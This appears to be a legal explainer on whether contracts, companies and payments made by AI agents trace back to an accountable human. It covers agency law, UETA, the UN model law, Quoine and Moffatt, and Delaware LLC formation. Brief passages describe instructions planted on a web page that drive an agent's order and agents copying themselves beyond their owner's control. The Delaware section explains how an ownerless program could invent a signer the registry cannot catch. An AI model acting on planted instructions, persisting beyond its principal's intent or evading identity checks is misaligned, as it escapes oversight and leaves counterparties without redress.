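# When the law requires a person behind contracts, companies, bank accounts and property

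## What the law means by a person, and why software is not one

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, which includes both human beings and companies. Most legal acts need a person behind them, such as the buyer in a sale, the customer of a bank or the owner of a building. Software can now negotiate a price, fill in the form that creates a company or order a payment, often with little supervision. But no legal system yet counts software itself as a person, so the law has to treat what the software did either as the act of a person or as no legal act.

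If software cannot act in law on its own account, an accountable human may have to stand behind everything important that it does. That would be reassuring, but whether one must depends on the detailed rules on contracts, companies, bank accounts and property, which differ a good deal from one another.

### Natural persons and legal entities

Lawyers call a human being a natural person. The other kind of person is a legal entity, or juridical person, which the law gives its own rights and duties. Nearly all legal systems recognise both kinds, according to Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), and companies are the most common legal entities.

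In the United States, the usual reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and academics. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* lists the Restatement's four kinds of person: an individual, an organisation with the legal capacity to have rights and obligations, a governmental body, and any other entity with that capacity. Personhood does not depend on intelligence, so a newborn baby is a person and can own a house, though an adult will have to manage it. A Delaware corporation is a person because Delaware law makes it one, and the same law determines what it can do. Trusts are a borderline case because many statutes treat them as entities, but the Restatement's commentary puts them among arrangements that cannot hold rights or bear liabilities directly.

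A company can own a warehouse, sign a lease, sue a customer who does not pay and be sued, all in its own name. This does not change when its shareholders die or sell their shares. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), the House of Lords applied this principle to a company in which one man, the boot manufacturer Aron Salomon, held all but six of the shares. Salomon had sold his business to the company, and when it failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. The judges held that the company was a separate person and that it alone owed the debts. Statute adds limited liability, which means the owners can lose what they put in, but creditors can normally collect only from the company's assets. Courts will sometimes "pierce the veil" and hold the owners liable in cases of fraud or injustice.

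A company still needs people to act for it. Its directors, officers and employees sign, pay and make promises on its behalf, and rules of attribution treat some of those acts as the company's own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that this reliance on people lets the law restrain companies, because the humans who control a company suffer when it breaks the rules and its officers can be personally liable.

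Theorists have long disagreed about whether a company by its nature needs humans. On what Chesterman calls the aggregate or contractarian theory, a company is shorthand for a group of people who have agreed to act as one, so a company with nobody in it makes no sense. On the concession theory, a company exists because the state provides for it, so the state could presumably provide for one without people. Realists hold that companies develop interests of their own. Judges have mostly decided cases without choosing among these theories, as the philosopher John Dewey observed in 1926, but that may become harder once software can run a company from day to day.

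### Agents and tools

The common law lets people act through others under the rules of agency, which is a relationship between two persons. The principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. If an employee orders stock for a shop within the limits of the job, the shop, not the employee, owes the price.

The limits of an agent's authority are seldom explicit. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a manager who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, when others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because someone in that position could reasonably believe that the urgent errand allowed for the most expensive option. Even without actual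 authority, an agent can bind the principal if an outsider reasonably believes the agent has authority because of something the principal said or did. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* calls this apparent authority. The agent owes the principal loyalty and reasonable care.

The law does not officially treat software as a person. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's comment that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An instrumentality is a thing a person uses to change their own legal position. Powell puts animals and inanimate objects in the same category, citing one US court that treated a dog as the dangerous weapon in an armed robbery and another that held that nobody can sue a dog. Chesterman compares software to a pen, because a writer is bound by what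 the pen writes even if it slips.

Software is also property. Somebody owns the copyright in it, somebody owns the machine it runs on, and most users hold a licence. Being property does not by itself rule out taking part in commerce. Roman law treated slaves as property but let them trade with a fund called the *peculium*, and Chesterman notes that some scholars have looked to this arrangement as a model for AI. The precedent is grim, and under it the master was still the legal person.

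The Restatement's position has less support than its authority suggests. The comment calls programs instrumentalities only "at present", which leaves room for a different rule later. Kolt points out that its drafters cited a single article in support, by Joseph Sommer in 2000, and none of the earlier scholars who disagreed. Sommer argued that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will, has no interests of its own and cannot be a party to a lawsuit. Powell replies that Sommer had in mind simple programs that follow fixed instructions, while newer systems respond to situations that nobody anticipated. This is a fair answer about will, but it doesn't address duties or lawsuits. Sommer's points about those hold for any program, however capable, until the law changes, though they also come close to assuming what he wanted to prove.

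Kolt cites academics for and against treating software as a legal agent. John Fischer argued in 1997 that a principal who uses a computer just as they would use a human agent should get the same legal treatment. Matthew Scherer adds that agency law already expects agents to use discretion, and sometimes to defy instructions. Anthony Bellia disagrees, because he thinks such a "principal" and "agent" would bear no resemblance to the real relationship. The strongest objection comes from an earlier book by Chesterman, which Kolt also quotes: a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's actual or apparent authority. If software were an agent, its user could therefore avoid liability in the most troublesome cases, when the software does something nobody wanted. The injured party would be left with a claim against a program that owns nothing. If the aim is to keep a person liable, treating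 software as a tool seems the better rule.

Because software is not a legal person, people harmed by it can find it harder to get compensation. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on liability for AI under English private law. The statement does not bind courts, but there are few decisions to compare it with, as the law firm Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) acknowledges. According to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), from the technology-law society SCL, the Taskforce's view is that AI has no legal personality and cannot owe duties, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what it does. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A shop therefore pays if a human assistant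 carelessly gives a customer dangerous advice, but if software gives the same advice, the customer generally has to show that a person was careless in building, choosing or supervising it, or had adopted the statement as their own. If everyone took reasonable care, the customer may have nobody to sue.

Legislatures could change all of this. States have given legal personality to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could do the same for AI, but that none has to and, for now, none should, because developers could use the AI's legal personality to avoid responsibility themselves. Some US states have already passed laws to prevent AI from being given legal personality.

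### The online shop

Suppose the owner of an AI agent gives it one instruction: set up an online shop, run it, and pass on the profits. Here, as in Kolt's work, an AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. The owner is the agent's principal in the everyday sense, however the Restatement defines the word.

Desai and Riedl mention two real cases close to the imagined agent. One businessman used AI tools to build a sales site, write its advertisements and deal with its customers, and when the software quoted wrong prices he honoured them. Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, where Claude sold goods at a loss and stocked up on tungsten cubes. In both cases the software worked for a person already in business, who bore the losses. The imagined agent also has to assemble the legal side of the business, for which it needs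 four things.

- **A supplier contract.** Somebody has to owe the supplier the price. Even this is less settled than it sounds: Blycha and colleagues quote Anthropic's warning to investors, in a November 2026 securities filing, that it is unclear when an AI agent's actions bind the user.
- **A company**, so that the shop's debts do not fall on the owner. A company registry, the public office that creates companies by accepting their filings, has to accept this one.
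- **A bank account**, to take customers' money and pay the supplier.
- **Premises**, say a storeroom, which somebody must own or rent.

### The accountability argument

The reassuring thought from the start of this section can now take a more exact form. It has four premises.

1. Every binding act is the act of some person.
2. Someone, such as the other party, a registry or a bank, learns who that person is at the time of the act.
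3. If the person is an entity, someone also learns which human is behind it.
4. A court or regulator can find that human and make them answer.

If all four hold, any consequential act of the shop's agent can be traced to a human who can be held to account. Blycha and colleagues describe the law's present method in much the same way. It grounds the actions of AI systems in legal persons, who are in turn tied to humans. They doubt that the method can keep up. They argue that the law must be able to settle, for every act of an agent, whom the agent acted for, what authority it had and who is liable for any loss, and that courts do this slowly and after the fact. These are good questions, though Blycha and colleagues have some stake in the diagnosis because their remedy is a registry of AI agents built to their own design.

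The premise that every binding act has a person behind it is close to true by definition, because a binding act creates rights or duties and only persons can have those. It therefore doesn't cover consequential acts that bind nobody. For example, a software agent might publish a false accusation that ruins a rival shop. The accusation binds nobody to anything, and under the English position on careful users, perhaps nobody will pay for the harm.

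The remaining premises are claims about what suppliers, registries, banks and courts do, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. For example, a supplier may know the name of the shop's company but not who owns it. A bank may have a copy of the owner's passport but be unable to find the owner five years later.

The phrase "the law requires a person" can refer to three separate requirements: that the act involve a person, that someone learn who that person is, and that someone check. A cash sale of a lamp at a market stall needs a buyer who is a person, but the seller need not ask for a name. A form may require a name and then be filed without anyone comparing it with a passport. Opening a bank account normally involves all three requirements: a customer, a name, and a check that the name is right.

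The checking comes mainly from laws against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as honest income. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standards. These have no direct legal force, so countries enact them in their own laws. The Task Force reviews the results and publicly lists countries that fall short. The national laws require banks and certain other firms to carry out customer due diligence, which means identifying their customers, understanding the purpose of the relationship and monitoring it for signs of crime. When the customer is a company, the firm must generally also look for its beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company.

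These rules developed around customers who speak for themselves or their companies, in person or online. When an AI agent gives the orders, a bank that is sure who the shop's owner is must still decide whether the owner has permitted the agent to give them. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. Jeff McMillan, a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, attributed this to the lack of an agreed standard for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised, or deciding who is liable when something goes wrong.

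## Contracts made by software: who is bound

Suppose the shop's software agent emails a supplier, agrees a price for 200 lamps and confirms the order, and the owner first learns of it from the invoice. The owner has to pay only if the emails made a contract and the law counts them as the owner's act. Lawyers call the second condition attribution.

### Parties without names

A contract needs at least two parties with legal capacity, an agreement between them and an intention to create legal obligations. English and American law usually also require consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something in return. Software has no capacity because it is not a legal person. Agreement and intention are less of an obstacle than they sound, because courts judge both mainly by what people say and do. If someone's words and conduct would lead a reasonable person to think they had accepted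 an offer, they have accepted it, whatever they privately thought.

Nothing on this list requires the parties to know each other's names. A driver who puts coins into a ticket machine makes a contract with the owner of the car park. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the driver accepts by paying. The driver may never learn who owns the car park, and the owner does not know who the driver is. Sellers who ask for a name usually do so because they are giving credit or because another law, such as an age limit, requires it.

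The common law even lets someone buy through another person without the seller knowing. Suppose a collector sends an assistant to buy a clock, and the assistant, acting within the collector's instructions, signs for it without mentioning the collector. The collector is then an undisclosed principal. The seller believes the assistant is the buyer, yet the collector can sue for the clock, and a seller who discovers the truth can claim the price from the collector. There are exceptions when the contract rules out undisclosed principals and, sometimes, when the buyer's identity matters too much to the seller. In *Said v Butt* (1920), a man who knew that a London theatre would not sell him a ticket had a friend buy him one for a first night. The English court held that he had no contract with the theatre.

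The rule is tolerable for sellers because the assistant is liable too. A seller who never hears of the collector can still hold the assistant, whom they took to be the buyer, to the contract. Software that takes the assistant's place can't be liable, so the lamp supplier can claim only against the shop's owner, if against anyone.

That is a practical reason not to treat software as a common-law agent, in addition to its inability to consent or owe duties. A human agent who claims authority the principal never gave normally has to compensate the other side, which a program cannot do. Agency law may still matter here, because the companies that supply programs can be agents. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v Workday*, in which a federal court in California in 2024 allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software, rather than the software itself, had acted as an employer's agent.

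### Attribution in the American statutes

In the United States, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, nevertheless uses the phrase "electronic agent". The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted this model statute for the states to enact, and every state except New York has done so, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that starts an action or responds to a message without a human reviewing it. The drafters explain in their official comment that the program is a tool despite this label, and that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for the results, "since the tool has no independent volition of its own".

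Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms, and so can an electronic agent and a human. This rules out the argument that the lamp order is void because no human intended it. The drafters say the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use. The Massachusetts legislature enacted the section almost word for word as *Automated transactions; contracts*.

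Section 9 of UETA treats an electronic message or signature as coming from someone if sending or signing it was that person's own act. The other side can prove this in any way, for instance by showing that a password or other security procedure was reliable. The official comment gives the example of a computer that its owner has programmed to order goods when stock runs low. The purchase order is the owner's, just as if the owner or an authorised employee had typed it. The owner's obligations under the order depend on the context, any agreement between the parties and the rest of contract law.

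Section 9 is close to circular, since it attributes an order to the owner if the order was the owner's act. The drafters wanted only to remove obstacles to electronic commerce and leave the ordinary law of contract alone. Their examples all involve a machine following rules that its owner chose. But a modern AI agent may have a user who typed one sentence, a company that hosts it and another company that trained the model, and UETA has no test for deciding whose act the agent's order is. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and suggested that courts could adapt the definition of an electronic agent when such programs arrived.

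UETA does not require anyone to give a name, either. The drafters give the example of a website visitor who clicks "I agree" to a promise to use the site's information only for personal purposes, and then breaks the promise. The click binds her even though she never identified herself. To enforce the promise, the site's owner has to prove that she was the one who clicked, perhaps by showing that she could not have obtained the information any other way.

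Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to recognise a contract solely because electronic agents helped to make it, provided their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act does not define when an action is attributable, so the lamp order depends on state law, which in most states means section 9 and the common law behind it. The Act's definition of a person, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers individuals, companies, government agencies and other legal or commercial entities, but does not list software.

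### The UN model law

In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which comes closer than earlier texts to identifying the person behind the contract. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide for legislators, and it has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5, like UETA, protects contracts that no human reviewed. Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, perhaps in the rules of a trading platform, that procedure governs. Otherwise the actions are attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

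The guide explains that this means the person with the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was, and what is usual in the trade or between the parties. The person need not know what the system is doing from moment to moment, and a surprising result does not by itself prevent attribution. These factors improve on section 9 because a court can apply them to an owner, a host and a developer and reach an answer. In the shop's case, most of them point to the owner, who started the agent and takes the profits.

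Attribution determines whose act it was, but UNCITRAL leaves liability to other law, along with any claim the owner may have against the company that provides the system. UNCITRAL also considered a rule for establishing what a party knew or intended when software made the contract. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but UNCITRAL left the question to judges.

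Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Countries can leave this article out because some drafters thought it unnecessary, or even harmful if it interfered with existing national rules on mistake.

The European Law Institute, an association of jurists, adopted model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts in 2025. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for contracts between businesses, but the Institute had not yet approved them in May 2026. Since the UN model law gives priority to the parties' own agreement, such terms could settle attribution between regular trading partners, but they would not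 help a supplier that has never dealt with the shop before.

### What a signature proves

In the United States, an electronic signature need not identify the person behind an order. Both UETA and E-SIGN define it as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts with the intent to sign. A typed name or a click on "I agree" is enough, and nobody has to check that the name is real. Such a signature is evidence that somebody agreed, but linking it to a particular person takes more evidence, such as a PIN, a cryptographic key or the history of an account.

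The European Union's 2014 regulation on electronic identification (eIDAS) recognises a stricter "qualified" electronic signature alongside simpler ones, and gives it the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. Only a natural person can be the signatory. A supervised provider must verify that person's identity, face to face or by an approved remote method, before issuing the necessary certificate. Companies use electronic seals instead, which show that a document came from the company but not which human approved it.

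Qualified signatures are poorly suited to AI agents. The signatory must be able to keep the signing key under their sole control, and an owner who gives the key to an agent puts that control in doubt. This is less of a problem for a company that lets its software apply a seal. Even a qualified signature does not always identify the signatory to the other party, because the certificate may show a pseudonym if it is marked as one. The certificate provider then knows who the human is, but the supplier does not. Most sales of goods need no qualified signature, so the supplier would rarely see one.

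### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The most detailed court ruling on contracts between programs is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from the Singapore Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader supplying it with offers to buy and sell. B2C2, an English company, traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone. The software based its prices on the other orders on the exchange. If there were too few, it used a fallback price Boonen had set for selling ether, which was 10 bitcoin for 1 ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

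On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. By 19 April hardly any orders were left. The exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, as at risk of being unable to repay. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have cost about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

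The judges readily found that the traders had made contracts. Neither side knew in advance that the trades would happen or on what terms, but both had chosen to deal through algorithms, and a contract arose when one algorithm accepted the other's offer. The traders' anonymity did not matter, because they had in effect agreed to deal with whichever user accepted their orders, and that user could be identified afterwards by a user number.

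The harder argument was about mistake. Under Singapore's common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. Equity, a separate body of rules that softens the common law, can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Quoine argued that its customers had believed they were paying roughly the market price. The court had to decide what B2C2 knew, since its software had made the trades while no human was watching.

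The majority examined what the programmer, Boonen, knew and intended. The software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour reflected what he had chosen when he wrote it. The judges asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. They also considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he learned of the exchange's problems only after the trades. The majority held that, in any case, the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades. The contracts stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2, under which a completed order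 was irreversible.

Two academics, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had criticised the trial judge's similar approach because it seemed to require a programmer to foresee the future. The majority replied that the programmer need only have had the general type of mistake in mind, not the particular one. That answer is reasonable for a trading program with a price typed into it. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, preferred to ask what B2C2 would have thought if it had known the circumstances when the trades took place. The majority considered that artificial, because the parties had never bargained for a chance to review their trades.

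The case is less helpful for an AI agent that runs on a language model, because the majority tied its test to deterministic programs. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind counts when the software is not deterministic. If the shop's agent accepts an absurd price, the engineers who trained the model will have known nothing about lamps, and the owner will not have known about the order. A court looking for a guilty programmer would almost never find one, and the other party would bear the loss. Mance's question can at least be answered in such a case, though the answer may be artificial.

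### The chatbot that promised a refund

A business can also lose money because of what its software tells customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, travelled and then applied for the reduction. The airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

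The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that idea. The member found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one against the other. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

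The case does not bind other courts, and it concerns negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement on which someone relies) rather than the making of a contract. The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Its argument that the chatbot was separately responsible still matters because users of more capable agents will be tempted to make it again. California, however, has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously (AB 316).

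### Three hard cases for the shop

Suppose first that the owner told the agent to spend no more than $2,000 on lamps, and it ordered $9,000 worth. If a human assistant had done this without apparent authority, the owner could refuse to pay, and the supplier could make a claim against the assistant. With software, the reasoning in the UETA comment suggests that the owner must pay, because someone who uses a tool answers for the result. The UN model law leads to the same result, because a surprising order is still the user's order. Article 8 would excuse the owner only if the supplier knew or should have known that something was wrong, and a supplier cannot see a private spending limit.

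An owner can therefore be more exposed through software than through an employee. In *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, Hoppe (2026) describes a similar position in American law, where someone must answer for every act of an AI agent, even one that went beyond what its user intended. Hoppe thinks this strains doctrines built on intent and clear authority. The result still seems right, because the owner, unlike the supplier, could have set a limit on the payment account.

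This result is harder to accept if an outsider caused the order, for example by planting instructions on a web page that the agent read. UNCITRAL's guide treats third-party interference as one source of unexpected actions, so the owner would again have to show that the supplier should have noticed. Under UETA, the owner could argue that the order was the outsider's act. But the drafters had in mind a hacker who sends a false order, whereas here the owner's own agent sent it.

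In the second case, the agent lists a $120 lamp at $1.20 by mistake. A customer who realises this is an error and orders 300 probably has no contract. Singapore's courts reached that result in the *Digilandmall* case, where buyers had ordered some 1,600 laser printers at 66 Singapore dollars each instead of 3,854. A customer who buys one lamp, thinking it a promotion, has a much better claim. UETA's special rule on errors protects human customers. Someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 can cancel if the seller's software offered no chance to correct the order, provided they report the error promptly, follow instructions for returning the goods and have not benefited from them. But the parties' contract and the general law of mistake govern errors by the software itself.

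If the customer is also using software, the *Quoine* test gives oddly different results for different buyers. Someone who builds a program to hunt for mispriced goods knows that the sellers it finds will be mistaken, so those purchases can be challenged. Someone who asks a general assistant to find a cheap lamp doesn't know this, and would probably get the lamp for $1.20. The shop's owner has a further difficulty if the agent did all the pricing. A clerk who mistypes a price had the correct one in mind, but here no human did, so the other side can argue that the software did what it was there to do.

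In the third case, nobody can show who deployed the agent. The supplier has shipped the lamps on credit to a rented storeroom and has only an email address and a trading name for the buyer. If several people ran the shop together for profit, a court might treat them as partners, as some US courts have treated members of decentralised autonomous organisations (groups that manage their funds through code on a blockchain). If one person ran it alone, that person owes the price, as an undisclosed principal would. But the supplier has to prove who ran the shop, and neither American statute requires anyone to keep records that would help.

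There may also be no such person. Blycha and colleagues count agents created by other agents, including copies an agent makes of itself, as AI agents. A copy might keep ordering lamps after the owner has closed the shop. Under the UN model law, a court could try to attribute the order to the owner, even if the owner didn't know about it. But it is hard to say that someone who has closed a shop is using a system to buy stock for it. If the order is nobody's act, there is no contract, and the supplier would have to try to recover the lamps.

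UNCITRAL's drafters discussed requiring disclosure of information such as the identity of whoever deploys a system, but left the matter to other laws. A supplier that wants to know who its customer is therefore has to ask, and the answer may well be the name of a company. The supplier can instead insist on payment before delivery.

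## Forming a company: which roles a human must fill

The lamp supplier's customer may be a company that the shop's software agent set up the week before. To set up a company, the agent has to find persons to fill several roles and get a company registry to accept a filing. Some of these roles require a human, and which ones do depends on the country, the type of company and, in the United States, the state.

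### The roles

| Role | What the person does | Who may fill it |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporator of a corporation, or "authorized person" of an LLC | Signs the founding document for filing | Human or entity |
| Shareholder of a corporation, or member of an LLC | Owns all or part of the company | Human or entity |
| Director of a Delaware corporation | Directs the business, with the rest of the board | Humans only |
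| Director of a UK company | Directs the business, with the rest of the board | Human or entity, but at least one human |
| Managing director of a German GmbH (private company) | Runs the company and represents it | Humans only |
| Manager of a Delaware LLC | Runs the company, if the members have handed over management | Human or entity |
| Registered agent in Delaware | Receives lawsuits and official mail | A human living in Delaware, an entity with an office there, or the LLC itself |
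| Communications contact of a Delaware LLC | Takes messages from the registered agent | Humans only |
| "Responsible party" for a US tax number | Controls the company, and appears by name on the tax-number application | Humans only, except for government bodies |

The incorporator is often an employee of a law firm or formation service who signs one document and has nothing more to do with the company. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, "any person, partnership, association or corporation" may form a corporation, wherever they are based. The owners can also be entities, such as other companies.

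The Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act* defines a member as a person whom the LLC has admitted. Its definition of a person includes natural persons, partnerships, trusts, corporations, governments and "any other individual or entity". An AI agent is not an individual, and it is an entity only if some law makes it one.

### Directors and managers

Under section 141(b) of the Delaware Code, a corporation's board has one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". California and Nevada have the same rule, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and Nevada also sets a minimum age of 18. The managing directors of a German GmbH must likewise be natural persons, with full legal capacity. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires only "at least one director who is a natural person", aged 16 or over, and the other directors can be companies. Parliament passed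 a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, but ten years later no government had brought it into force.

A human director does not have to make many decisions. A Delaware board can leave daily business to officers, who can leave it to software, and the certificate of incorporation can give the board's powers to other persons. A director could also vote for whatever the software proposes. But the director owes duties to the corporation. The certificate can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law.

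Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the corporation's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on the expertise of any "other person" chosen with reasonable care. Software is not a person, so the last category may not cover a director who acts directly on a program's advice. The director would probably be safer if an officer had reviewed the advice and presented it to the board.

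The LLC Act gives members and managers much the same defence, but does not require them to be natural persons. The members run the company unless their agreement gives the job to a manager. Section 18-401 of the Delaware Code provides only that "a person may be named or designated as a manager". The manager of the shop's LLC could therefore be a second LLC, managed by a third. Managers can also delegate "any or all" of their powers to other persons under section 18-407, irrevocably if they wish. Software cannot officially be the manager, but the Act does not require a chain of managers to end with a human.

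### A Delaware certificate, line by line

Suppose the agent decides to form a Delaware LLC called Harbour Lamps. The Delaware Division of Corporations' template, *Certificate of Formation of a Limited Liability Company* (2023), has two numbered items and a space for a signature.

1. **The company's name.** It must include "LLC" or the equivalent, and normally has to differ from every other name on the register. The agent writes "Harbour Lamps LLC".
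2. **The registered office and registered agent.** The agent enters the name and Delaware address of a firm that provides this service for a fee.
3. **The signature of an "Authorized Person"**, with the name printed underneath.

The template has no line for the members, the managers or the nature of the business, though the members may add other matters. The agreement that settles who owns and runs the LLC is not filed with the state, and it can be oral or implied. A Delaware corporation discloses slightly more, because its certificate includes the incorporator's name and mailing address. The certificate includes the first directors' names only if the incorporator's powers end on filing, and it need not name the shareholders.

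Under section 18-204 of the Delaware Code, whoever signs the LLC certificate swears, under penalty of perjury, that its facts are true to the best of their knowledge and belief. These facts are little more than a name and an address. The signer can also act through an agent, whose authority need not be in writing and who "need not exhibit evidence" of it when filing. If the certificate conforms to law and the fee is paid, the Secretary of State stamps it "Filed". Unless there was actual fraud, the stamp is conclusive proof of the date and time of filing, but it does not prove that the signer exists.

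Delaware's registry mostly records what it receives, without comparing it with a passport or anything else. It leaves verification to the registered agents.

Since January 2019 these agents have had to take "reasonable steps to verify the identity of potential customers", under the Delaware Division of Corporations' *Registered Agent Customer Entity Verification Requirements*. They can do this by hand, with software or by collecting documents. They must also compare customers' names with the US Treasury's sanctions lists. The Division does the checks for companies formed without a Delaware agent, such as those that residents set up for themselves.

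The registered agent must keep the name, business address and telephone number of the LLC's communications contact. The contact must be a natural person and may be a member, manager, officer, employee or "designated agent" of the LLC. State law does not require the registered agent to ask who owns the company. The Delaware Division of Corporations says in its FAQ that an agent who collects the names of members or directors must also check them against the sanctions lists, which gives agents a small reason not to collect them.

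The Delaware Division of Corporations audits registered agents and can refuse filings from those who break the rules. But it warns on its public list of agents that they "are not regulated by the State of Delaware", presumably as advice to choose carefully. An LLC that does not keep its contact up to date may lose its registered agent, and if it does not find another within 30 days, the state cancels its certificate.

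The contact's details are not public. A supplier who looks up Harbour Lamps can find out who signed the certificate and who receives lawsuits against the company, but both may work for the same formation service.

### Do "human touches" keep software out?

In the summer of 2025, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, discussed AI agents with the state's AI commission. Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox* reports the secretary's view that agents could be used to raise money or buy companies, but probably not to start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. Shortly before, the governor had signed a resolution that required the commission to plan a testing scheme for such agents. The Delaware Governor's Office's *Legislative Advisory #20* (2025) dates the resolution 23 July.

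The most obvious role for a human is signing the certificate. Only a person can be the authorised person who signs, so an AI agent cannot sign for itself, but an existing company also counts as a person, and the Delaware Code accepts electronically transmitted signatures. If the shop's owner tells the agent to form a company and the agent types the owner's name on the certificate, the signature is probably the owner's, for the same reason that the lamp order was. The oath is harder to attribute to the owner, because an owner who has not read the certificate has no particular beliefs about it, though one who has approved the name and the registered agent would have little left to read.

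Delaware's rules for registered agents also put humans in the process. An individual agent must generally be present at a location in the state, and an entity must keep an office there that is generally open. An entity that serves more than 50 companies must have an officer, director or managing agent in the office who is a natural person. No agent may work solely through the internet. But these people work for the registered agent and don't need to know anything about the shop.

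The Act also requires the LLC itself to name a human as its communications contact. If the contact asks, the LLC must also name a human who has access to a record that the company is required to keep. Neither person has to own or control anything. A freelance assistant whom the software hires by email could serve as the contact.

The secretary was therefore right about software that acts for nobody, since there would be no person on whose behalf it could sign. The remark is much less convincing for a software agent with an owner. Such an agent can choose the company's name, hire the registered agent, and fill in and submit the certificate, and the statute does not require a human to do any of that.

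A program with no owner could also invent a signer and a contact, and the registry would have no way to detect this. The main obstacle would be the registered agent's identity check, and its strictness depends on what that firm considers reasonable. If the certificate were accepted, it is unclear whether the company would exist. Under section 18-201, an LLC is formed on filing if there has been "substantial compliance" with the formation rules, and a court would have to decide whether a certificate that no person signed can meet that standard.

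Patibanda-Sanchez also asked the commission whether Delaware should let an AI tool form an LLC. A year later, the secretary and John Nay, the head of the company Norm Ai, wrote about AI-run companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) cite an argument from a 2023 essay Nay co-wrote that nothing in the law of several states clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company without a human in charge. That argument is about running a company, and Delaware's LLC rules are even looser for running one than for forming one.

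### The tax number

Harbour Lamps now exists, but it will usually need an Employer Identification Number, a nine-digit federal tax number, before it can open a bank account. The company applies for one by filing Form SS-4 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An LLC with one owner and no employees often doesn't need the number for federal tax purposes alone.

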